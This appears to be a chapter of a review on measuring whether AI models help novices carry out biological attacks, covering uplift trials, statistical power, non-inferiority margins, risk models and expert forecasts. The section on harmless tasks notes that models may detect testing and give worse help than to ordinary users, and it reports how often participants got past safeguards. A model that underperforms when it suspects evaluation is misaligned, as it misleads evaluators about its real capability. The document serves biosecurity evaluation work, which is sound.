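Tecovirimat, which the FDA approved for smallpox in July 2018, went through this process. Researchers tested it in monkeys and rabbits infected with viruses related to smallpox. In the main monkey studies, all the untreated animals died, while most of those treated from the fourth day after infection survived. When treatment began on the sixth day, only half survived. The researchers then chose a human dose that produced higher levels of the drug in the blood than those that had protected the monkeys. In the main safety trial, 359 healthy volunteers took the drug without serious problems. A trial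 of that size could still miss a serious side effect that occurs in nearly one person in 100, a risk far more acceptable in a smallpox treatment than in a headache pill.

The monkeys had been infected with the virus that causes mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, so the animal results could be partly checked in people when human mpox spread widely from 2022. In a randomised trial with 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo, reported in 2024, sores healed no faster with tecovirimat than with a placebo. A second international trial was similarly disappointing. These trials weaken the case for relying on the animal results, and they suggest that a government with a stockpile of tecovirimat should not count on it alone. They do not prove that the drug would fail against smallpox, because the monkeys had a far deadlier illness and many of the patients started treatment late.

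The FDA's decision was still reasonable. Without the Animal Rule, there would have been no approved treatment, and a stockpiled drug harms nobody while it is in storage, even if it doesn't work.

### Which tools work for misuse

Of medicine's practices, learning from harm after release is the least applicable to catastrophic AI misuse. Suppose a drug would cause 1,000 deaths from liver failure, but regulators notice the problem and withdraw it after 50. They have prevented the other 950. If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic that kills a million people, withdrawing the model afterwards prevents none of those deaths. Monitoring can still catch precursor events, but a regulator can't approve a model with a known gap in its safety evidence and expect to learn from the first few victims which dangers the evidence missed.

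Restricted distribution transfers better from medicine to misuse risks. Offering a model only to vetted laboratories resembles the Tysabri programme. But Tysabri's patients were not trying to deceive their doctors, whereas an attacker may pose as a legitimate scientist or actually be one.

The Animal Rule is a useful precedent for substitute evidence. Uplift trials rely on harmless stand-in tasks, much as tecovirimat's developers relied on related viruses. The rule's conditions suggest that researchers should be able to explain why success at a stand-in would predict success at the harmful task, use more than one stand-in, and measure whether people complete the work instead of how well they answer questions about it. They should also test directly whatever they ethically can.

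However, a misleading stand-in used to test an AI model can do much more harm than misleading monkey data used to approve a drug, because it can put a dangerous model on sale. Substitute evidence that is good enough to approve a smallpox drug may therefore be too weak to clear an AI model.

Regulators can also use ruling-out margins, which set the increase in risk a study must exclude, for misuse, but not by counting attacks. Excluding a 30% increase in heart attacks and strokes takes about 611 events, and regulators can't wait for that many attacks. The margin has to apply to an outcome researchers can count in a trial, such as the number of novices who complete a stand-in task.

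## Trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology

The largest published trial to count how many novices complete stand-in tasks in a laboratory was run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that AI made no significant difference. Some readers concluded that the need for hands-on skill still protects the public, and others that the models of 2025 were not good enough yet. The trial was too small to settle which group is right, but its results do rule out some answers.

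### Eight weeks at the bench

The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

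Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as their main outcome. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

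| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

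None of these differences was statistically significant, though growing cells came close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in that task was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and did reach significance. That is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers tested several tasks in two sets of participants and did not correct for the number of tests. But other measures point the same way. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers split the four later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. (These are not 21 separate confirmations, since nobody reaches a late step without passing the early ones.)

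The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which made sense because so few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. But this analysis was not part of the original plan, and it uses the easier tasks to help estimate the effect on the hard ones. A modest benefit is probably the best guess from these data, though an uncertain one.

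### What the trial could and could not exclude

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Outside experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only about one participant in 17 finished, so the trial had much less power than its size suggests.

If the AI models of 2025 had doubled novices' completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference, using the usual normal approximation. That figure and the sample sizes below are new calculations from the published counts, not results from the paper. The researchers calculated similar power themselves: 36% to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling.

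The trial excludes a large effect in percentage points, but not as a ratio. The interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so a doubling remains possible, as does the 2.1-fold increase the researchers planned for. In percentage points, the completion rate was 1.4 points lower with AI, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The upper end is well below both the planned increase of 21.6 points and the 15 points that the forecasters predicted. The models of 2025 therefore did not bring two in five novices through the core tasks, but they may have doubled a small chance of success.

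Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. A modest reduction seems right, because the trial had at least a 95% chance of a non-significant result if AI makes no difference, and about a 60% chance if AI doubles the completion rate. Someone who initially considered those two possibilities equally likely, and learned only that the result was not significant, should end up about 61% confident that AI makes no difference. The actual counts, which slightly favoured the internet group, raise that to roughly 70%.

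### From test scores to laboratory work

The result was surprising because AI models had done so well on written tests, including one on which a model beat 94% of expert virologists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied the stage in between, novices using AI to solve hard biology problems on a computer. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. They got about 5% of the answers right with only the internet and just over 17% with AI.

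Novices with AI were about 3.4 times as accurate as those without it. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. The effect is still large, and chance is a poor explanation for it because the interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. On the virology test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%.

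The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, though. On a test of molecular biology, AI scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. Even before they enter a laboratory, novices get less from a model than it can offer, because they ask poor questions or don't know which answers to trust. Benchmark questions usually come from experts who know the right terms, so a high score shows how well the model can answer an expert.

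Physical skill might account for the rest of the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues checked this by looking for where the laboratory participants went wrong in assembling DNA. According to participants' notebooks, only 29 people in the AI group made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41%. The rate had originally seemed about half that because 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials, but many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones.

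Much of the bad advice had come from the models, and those of 2026 no longer make the same mistakes. If good advice had brought all 60 people who requested materials up to a 41% success rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group against 18% of the internet group. This estimate likely overstates the effect of good advice, and therefore the danger, because the 29 who chose correctly were probably more careful or capable than the others.

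In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half the novices in the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher, but fewer than 7% of that group completed all three core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, so written advice may be a poor substitute for watching somebody do the work.

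### Trials that grade plans

Laboratory trials are slow, so most researchers have asked people to write an attack plan and had experts grade it. In an early trial, RAND assigned 45 people in 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a 2023 language model. The plans written with AI did not score significantly higher, and a difference that large would arise by chance 64% of the time. OpenAI then tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and also found no significant benefit.

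Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed these studies and concluded that access to information through current models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. The studies could not establish this. Even if RAND had divided its 15 teams as evenly as possible, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if it was large enough to lift an average team above roughly 93% of the others. Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the classroom exercise that helped raise alarm in 2023 was better supported. The exercise involved about a dozen students and had no comparison group, so it couldn't show that AI gave them anything a search engine would not.

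Amazon published a much larger study in July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The nuclear plans were for acquiring and smuggling material. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course, but none had a degree in the subject. In each domain, one group planned with the internet alone and another with an unreleased AI model. A third group planned with the internet on the first day and used the model to revise its plans on the second. The researchers could therefore measure how much the model helped with writing a plan from scratch and with improving an existing one. Experts graded every plan without knowing whether AI had contributed.

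Only the radiological plans met Amazon's definition of material uplift, and biology showed the least sign of it. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological cases, compared with 68% of the radiological ones. Amazon changed the model before release, and the revised model passed a repeat of the test.

The biological part was a better study than RAND's. It compared 49 people who planned with AI from the start to 90 who did not, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation. But to count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant in both comparisons, even after a correction that makes the test stricter as researchers examine more measures. It also had to amount to at least 10% of the grading scale in both.

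If each comparison has 80% power and they are independent, both will succeed only 64% of the time:

| Rule for declaring uplift | Chance of missing a real uplift | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison is significant | 20% | 5% |
| Both comparisons are significant | 36% | 0.25% |
| Either comparison is significant | 4% | 9.75% |

Amazon's rule resembles the one in the second row, which nearly eliminates false alarms but misses 36% of the dangers. In practice, the comparisons share some participants and tend to succeed or fail together, so the true miss rate is probably somewhat lower.

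The other two conditions make a miss more likely. If the researchers corrected for 20 measures, the power of a comparison would fall from 80% to about 41%, and two independent comparisons would both succeed only 17% of the time. The overall chance of passing could be much higher, though, if the model improved many measures, since each would be another chance to pass. If the model's true benefit is exactly 10% of the scale, the estimate will fall short of the minimum effect about half the time in each comparison, however many participants there are.

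Gupta and colleagues defend the rule as a way to be confident that any uplift they report is substantial and not noise. It makes the radiological finding hard to dismiss, but an attacker needs only one kind of help. The researchers found that the two kinds changed in opposite directions in at least one domain, so a model could help a lot with writing plans but not with revising them, and still pass. A finding of "no material uplift" in biology is therefore good evidence against a large, general benefit, but weak evidence against a narrower one.

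A second test in the study tends to support the same conclusion. Experts estimated how likely the AI-assisted plans were to cause mass casualties if someone carried them out. For biology, the average estimate was 2.6% among scientific experts and 19.6% among specialists in terrorism and security. The researchers used the lower figure, which was below their 4% threshold; the higher one was far above it. Using the lower figure is defensible because an attack fails if either the science or the logistics fail. But the result depends heavily on that choice, and neither figure measures uplift, since some of the plans would have been just as good without AI.

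The newest trial, from November 2026, is a small study described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, using either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was far out of line with the rest. The company wrote that "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". That doesn't follow, because comparing two AI models can show only whether one helps more than the other, not whether either helps at all.

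Using an existing model as the baseline makes sense if attackers can already get it, since withholding the new one would then achieve little. But this baseline can hide a gradual rise in risk. If each new model raises novices' success rate by 20% over the last, each may look acceptable beside its predecessor, yet after four models novices are about twice as likely to succeed. A trial should therefore also include a group with no AI, to measure the total increase. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

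### Old models and unusual attackers

Companies launched four new leading models during the eight-week laboratory trial, according to METR. Participants got two models released during the trial, the second with only four days left. The results appeared six months later. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how much the questions had changed by November 2026, when one test measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. A trial of mid-2025 models provides little evidence about that ability.

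Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers run on every model. If a trial shows how much real help a given benchmark score corresponds to, the score becomes more informative for the next model. He accepts that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once anyone can download the model. The link between scores and real help may also change as people get better at using AI.

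Real attackers would differ from the participants in ways that make the trial too reassuring in some respects and too alarming in others. The participants earned an hourly wage, could not ask another person for help and could not study the tasks at home, whereas an attacker might work for a year and recruit a friend with a biology degree. Two fifths of the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work, which a determined attacker surely would. However, participants who uploaded more images or used AI more did not do significantly better. On the other hand, the participants had a working laboratory and all the materials they needed, and they did not have to hide from the police.

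The choice to test complete novices may matter most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with much expertise, partly to keep their existing skill from inflating the measured effect. Random assignment already prevents this, since it gives both groups the same existing skill on average. Their better reason is that safety policies mostly focus on whether AI creates *new* attackers. But a regulator cares about every attacker, so trials should also include biology graduates. Trials with teams of experts would be harder still, because few experts are available to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

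### Harmless tasks and models that notice tests

Stand-in tasks can also mislead. The laboratory trial did well by two of the standards in the FDA's Animal Rule, because it used several tasks and measured whether people completed them. But it simplified some tasks and treated them as separate exercises, so nobody had to complete a whole project. Real projects fail when a small mistake in one stage spoils the next, and the trial could not show whether AI is particularly good or particularly bad at catching such mistakes.

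Small details of a task can also hide an effect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI improved scores on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology problem on which people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, so a trial using only that problem would have found no benefit. The researchers suspect AI didn't help there because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, and finding it was the main thing AI could have helped with.

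Advanced models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. They might then refuse, or give worse help than they would give an ordinary user, and the trial would understate the danger. This problem seems smaller in the laboratory trial, where 77 people asked everyday questions about harmless work over two months, than in Amazon's, where participants played attackers with detailed invented biographies. But harmless questions don't reveal whether the model would refuse to help with the dangerous version. Researchers can measure ability and safeguards separately, using a version of the model that rarely refuses for the first and the version customers get for the second. They should also read the conversations, since a model that gives vague or wrong answers only when the subject looks dangerous may be more capable than those answers suggest.

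In Zhang and colleagues' study, safeguards did not seem to obstruct people much. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. That figure may overstate how easily people got past the safeguards, because it counts everyone who didn't mention a problem, including any who never met a safeguard.

### Testing against a ruling-out margin

Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments and developers must either show that AI models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards. A non-inferiority trial could show the former, unlike an ordinary trial, by testing whether any increase in novices' success is smaller than a set margin.

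The laboratory trial was not designed this way, but its intervals show what would have happened:

| Largest increase in completing the core tasks that the regulator would tolerate | Upper end of the 95% interval | Would the models of 2025 have passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.62-fold | Yes |
| Twofold | 2.62-fold | No |
| 10 percentage points | 6.9 points | Yes |
| 5 percentage points | 6.9 points | No |

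Whether the models pass this trial depends on the margin, so a regulator has to choose the margin before anyone sees the data. On the task of growing cells, the interval ran from 0.97 to 1.62, so the models would have passed with a twofold margin even though they probably helped somewhat.

Choosing the margin requires some idea of how success in a trial relates to real attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. If they are right, a fivefold margin would be far too generous for most regulators. But this is expert judgement about a hypothetical result, so it can only be a starting point.

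Sceptics can reply that such trials would have to be impossibly large, because so few novices succeed. The number of people needed does rise steeply as the completion rate falls. If AI makes no difference, a trial with an 80% chance of excluding the margin, and at most a 5% chance of clearing a model that reaches it, needs roughly this many people in each group:

| Completion rate without AI | To exclude a 1.5-fold increase | To exclude a twofold increase | To exclude a threefold increase |
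|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 103 | 41 |
| 6.6% (as in the trial) | 1,070 | 365 | 145 |
| 1% | 7,400 | 2,500 | 1,000 |

With about 76 people per group, the laboratory trial would have had only a 31% chance of excluding a doubling even if the models had given no help. A developer could fairly object to failing such a test, because a useless model would usually fail it too.

The 365 people per group needed at the trial's completion rate is a large number, though not an impossible one. The original trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that price 730 people would cost $9 million, but METR notes that most of the costs are fixed, so the real figure should be lower. Many pivotal drug trials cost several times as much. If developers shared one internet-only comparison group, testing three models would take 1,460 people instead of 2,190. Righetti thinks the main obstacle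 is finding people who can run such trials well, rather than money, since the first one took a team of four more than a year.

The objection is much stronger when the completion rate is 1%, because a trial then needs 2,000 people in total to rule out even a threefold increase. Researchers can raise the rate by giving participants more time, recruiting people with some training or counting an intermediate step. But a longer trial's results are more out of date when they arrive, trained people are not novices, and someone who completes an intermediate step may never finish the task. In the trial, AI seemed to help people progress through the steps of assembling DNA, but a smaller share of the AI group finished the task.

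A regulator could instead set the margin in percentage points. At the trial's completion rate, ruling out a ten-point rise takes about 76 people per group, almost exactly the number who took part, and a lower rate would require even fewer. But this works only if the stand-in task is about as hard as the real task. Suppose 6.6% of novices complete the stand-in and only one in 10,000 could complete a real weapon. Knowing that AI raised the stand-in rate by less than ten points would then be little help in judging whether it had made the one-in-10,000 chance five times larger. A ratio may carry over better from an easy task to a hard one, although nobody has shown that it does.

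The low completion rate is therefore a good reason not to require a strict margin, such as a 1.5-fold increase, on a task that almost nobody finishes. But it doesn't justify going back to the ordinary test, which would have just as few successes and whose result would be taken as reassurance. A practical compromise would be to require a trial large enough to exclude a doubling on a task that 10% to 20% of novices can complete alone, which takes about 100 to 230 people per group. Results on harder tasks would be reported with their full intervals.

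## Turning capability tests into estimates of risk

If an AI model doubles novices' success in the laboratory, the number of additional epidemics to expect depends on how many people could use the help, how many of them want to cause an epidemic, and what else might stop them. Laboratory trials don't measure these things, so researchers have to estimate them separately and combine the results.

### From capable people to deaths a year

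Righetti built a model with six parameters to do this at GovAI, a research institute. It covers attackers who work alone or in groups of up to five and try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The parameters are:

1. how many people have the education and money to attempt it
2. the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
3. the share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police
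4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic
6. how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti estimates the first four separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, science graduates and everyone else. He then imagines that AI models pass two tests while no safeguards are in place. In one, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the other, expert judges rate the attack plans that graduates write with AI as satisfactory. The arrows show how his estimates change from today to that scenario:

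| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, would overcome other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Of those, would try each year (per million) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack each year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

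(Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be stopped, but his text shows that it is the share who would succeed.)

Adding the three groups together puts the yearly chance of an attack at 0.8% today and 5.7% in the AI scenario. Righetti estimates that about one release in five would start an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 1.1%. His own figures, from 100,000 random simulations, are 0.15% and 1.05%.

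Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, based mainly on natural epidemics. Multiplying that by 0.16% gives about 4,000 deaths a year, yet he reports 2,000, rising to 14,000 with AI. He calls these expected deaths, but they are the medians of his simulations. A few simulations with very deadly epidemics pull the average well above the median. If his estimates have the usual skewed (lognormal) shape, the width of his ranges implies averages about four times as large, or roughly 8,000 and 57,000 deaths a year. The threshold formula uses the average, so a regulator who used the medians would underestimate the harm.

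Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians for the AI scenario were lower than Righetti's:

| | Today (90% range) | AI scenario (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |
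| Deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before answering, so their agreement with him is weak confirmation. They also disagreed with one another, and for some parameters one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap another's. The six experts alone thought the chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.2% to 0.6%, a threefold increase compared with Righetti's sevenfold one.

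The ratio between Righetti's two probabilities is more reliable than either figure, because much of the uncertainty affects both equally. If twice as many releases start epidemics as he thinks, both probabilities double and the second is still seven times the first. The large overlap between the ranges for today and for the AI scenario therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

### How much of the increase comes from the test

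In Righetti's scenario, the laboratory trial directly shows only that more science graduates can make a virus. Changing that one number in the table raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI would double biologists' success rate, which brings the total to 0.6%, and multiply everyone else's by ten, which brings it to 0.7%. Finally, he assumes that twice as many people without doctorates would try, because they would know they were more likely to succeed, which brings the total to 1.1%.

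Only about a third of the increase comes directly from the trial result. The planning test adds nothing to the increase because Righetti assumes that better plans would roughly make up for the newly capable people being less skilled than those who could succeed without AI.

The assumption about willingness matters so much because the parameters multiply. If twice as many people without doctorates tried today, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise by only 0.04 percentage points, since few of them could succeed. Once AI has improved their skills, the same doubling would add about 0.45 points. Righetti's simulations also show this effect. If 10% of science graduates could make a virus but no more of them wanted to than do now, the median would stay below 10,000 deaths a year. If one in a million wanted to but their skills were unchanged, it would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it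 would exceed 100,000.

Willingness to attack is one of the hardest parameters to estimate. Righetti's review of past cases suggested about two comparable would-be attackers with science degrees in 30 years, or 0.01 per million graduates a year. Known plots against US presidents suggest a rate of about 0.1 per million people. When he asked forecasters about science graduates, their answers ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million, and he suspected some had misread the question. The public record may also be badly incomplete. Some specialists told him the true number of people pursuing ricin in the United States is more than 30 times the public count. Intelligence agencies could perhaps narrow the range, but a bigger laboratory trial could not, because it would not measure willingness.

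### What a larger group of experts expected

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues put similar questions to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Righetti used some of their answers in his model, so the survey and the model are not independent.

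The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
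| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop people from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a legal requirement that synthetic DNA companies screen customers and orders. The experts also assumed that developers would not make the leading models available for download. Their figures imply that the safeguards would remove nearly 90% of the added risk. This estimate is useful evidence of what specialists believe, but nobody had tested whether the safeguards would work that well.

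Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, so the median expert's answer, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 77 forecasters, before they knew the results of the novice trial, their median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two groups were different and the second also considered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, forecasters seem to find a test score more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model has achieved it and no epidemic has followed.

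The middle half of those 77 forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and they covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Sixty-five people answered again after learning that AI had made no significant difference in the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and the rest made no change. The median fell to 0.2%. Despite their expertise in the laboratory, virologists had made the least accurate predictions of the trial's results. Their median forecast was that 40% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, and only 5% did.

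### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Righetti's model treats making a virus as one step. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide an attack into more of them, from planning to release. If an attacker has to complete every step, the chance of success is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of completing a step after completing all the earlier ones.

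Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, then a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 20% chance of releasing the result effectively. The overall chance is 0.1%. Here is what different kinds of AI help would do:

| What AI improves | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% |
| Planning, from 50% to 100% | 0.2% |
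| Laboratory work, from 5% to 50% | 1% |
| Every step, by a factor of two | 1.6% |

Perfect help with planning can only double the attacker's chances, because planning was already the easiest step. If the laboratory work were impossible, better planning would make no difference. A model can therefore get top marks on biology questions without making an attack much more likely. Anterola and colleagues find that tests concentrate on knowledge and planning, where some models already score near the maximum, and provide little evidence about the physical steps. However, the last row shows that a model giving moderate help at every step can do more harm than one giving excellent help at only one.

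Multiplying success rates measured separately for each step can underestimate the overall chance of success. Suppose one attacker in ten is highly competent and has an 80% chance of completing each of two steps, while the others have a 5% chance. The average success rate is 12.5% per step, and multiplying the averages gives an overall chance of 1.6%. The true figure is 6.6%, because the people who complete the first step are mostly competent. The novice trial tested its tasks as separate exercises, so multiplying its success rates would be the same mistake. Righetti allows for this by raising his estimate of how many people who succeed in the laboratory would also overcome the other obstacles.

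Attackers may also have several ways to complete a step. Anterola and colleagues think this is true of getting materials and of releasing the agent. If each route has its own chance of working and the attacker can try them all, the chance of completing the step is

p = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

where r is the chance for each route. Three routes with a 20% chance each give a 49% chance overall. An analyst who considered only one of them would think the barrier more than twice as strong as it is. Closing one route completely would still leave a 36% chance. (If all three routes would fail for the same reason, such as the attacker's poor judgement, having three helps much less.)

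A difficult step is a good reason to doubt that help with an easier one matters much, but only if attackers cannot avoid the difficult step and it stays difficult. Anterola and colleagues warn that design software and laboratory automation are already weakening some physical barriers. Their warning is about the trend, since none of the research they cite shows AI carrying out an attack from start to finish.

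### Why a number works better for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues wanted to find a minimum level of danger at which every AI company would have to add safeguards. They started from the same formula for both cyberattacks and biological attacks, in which expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm from each success.

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so the formula can be checked against estimates of actual losses. One estimate of the worldwide cost, based largely on victim surveys and security spending, is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI alone received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. Anterola and colleagues admit that they chose their figures for each type of attack to add up to $500 billion, so those figures are less well supported than the total.

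Their proposed floor, which doesn't depend on those dollar figures, would require safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. No model released before 2026 had done this. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview later succeeded in six of ten.

They conclude that the evidence in biology cannot yet support a numerical floor. Nobody has observed the number of serious attempts in a normal year, the success rate of a complete attack or the number of deaths it would cause. Experts can estimate all three, but there is no record of past attacks to check the estimates against. Biology also lacks a test like the 32-step simulation, which covers a whole attack, is still hard for the best models and has support from several companies.

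The closest available evidence comes from Anthropic's own uplift trials. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the twofold level the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so all of these differences could be noise.

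Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe what a biological floor should look like. It might apply when simulations based on expert estimates give at least a 10% chance that AI has doubled attackers' overall chance of success, provided that AI helps with the steps that currently stop them. The 10% matches the standard of proof in the virology example. But the expert estimates needed for those steps don't exist yet.

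For cyberattacks, the lower bound is a test result, and incident data mainly help to show why that result matters. Biology lacks both the incidents and a comparable test. Researchers could partly fill the gap in testing with a longer trial in which novices complete a whole harmless project, with each stage depending on the one before.

### How earlier estimates fared

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced its first assessment of bioterrorism risk in 2006. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed it in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. The council also criticised the models as needlessly complicated and far more detailed than the data could support, and questioned how they represented terrorists' behaviour. DHS staff responded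 by alleging "significant scientific and factual inaccuracies" in the review. According to a May 2008 letter that DHS attached to the response, the reviewers wanted the government to discard the assessment.

The complaint about behaviour matters most when comparing safeguards. Suppose a terrorist has a 60% chance of choosing an agent that would kill 1,000 people and a 40% chance of choosing one that would kill 800. The expected death toll is 920. A vaccine then makes the first agent harmless. If the model keeps the terrorist's choices fixed, the expected toll falls to 320, and the vaccine appears to remove 65% of the risk. But a terrorist who has heard about the vaccine will choose the other agent and kill 800 people, so the vaccine removes only 13% of the risk.

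Righetti's model uses only six parameters, which avoids excessive detail, and it allows for AI's effect on how many people attempt an attack. It doesn't include attackers who switch from one company's AI model to another's, so anyone using it to judge a safeguard on a single product would have to add that.

Estimates of laboratory accidents have differed even more. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby started from recorded infections among laboratory workers and estimated that a laboratory working on an especially transmissible flu virus had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year of starting a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who did such research in Rotterdam, replied in 2015 with a calculation in which he lowered the risk for each of his laboratory's extra precautions. It implied that a virus would escape and spread less than once in a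 billion years. Lynn Klotz, an arms control specialist, disputed this calculation. Righetti cites their exchange as a case of experts reaching vastly different conclusions even with similar models.

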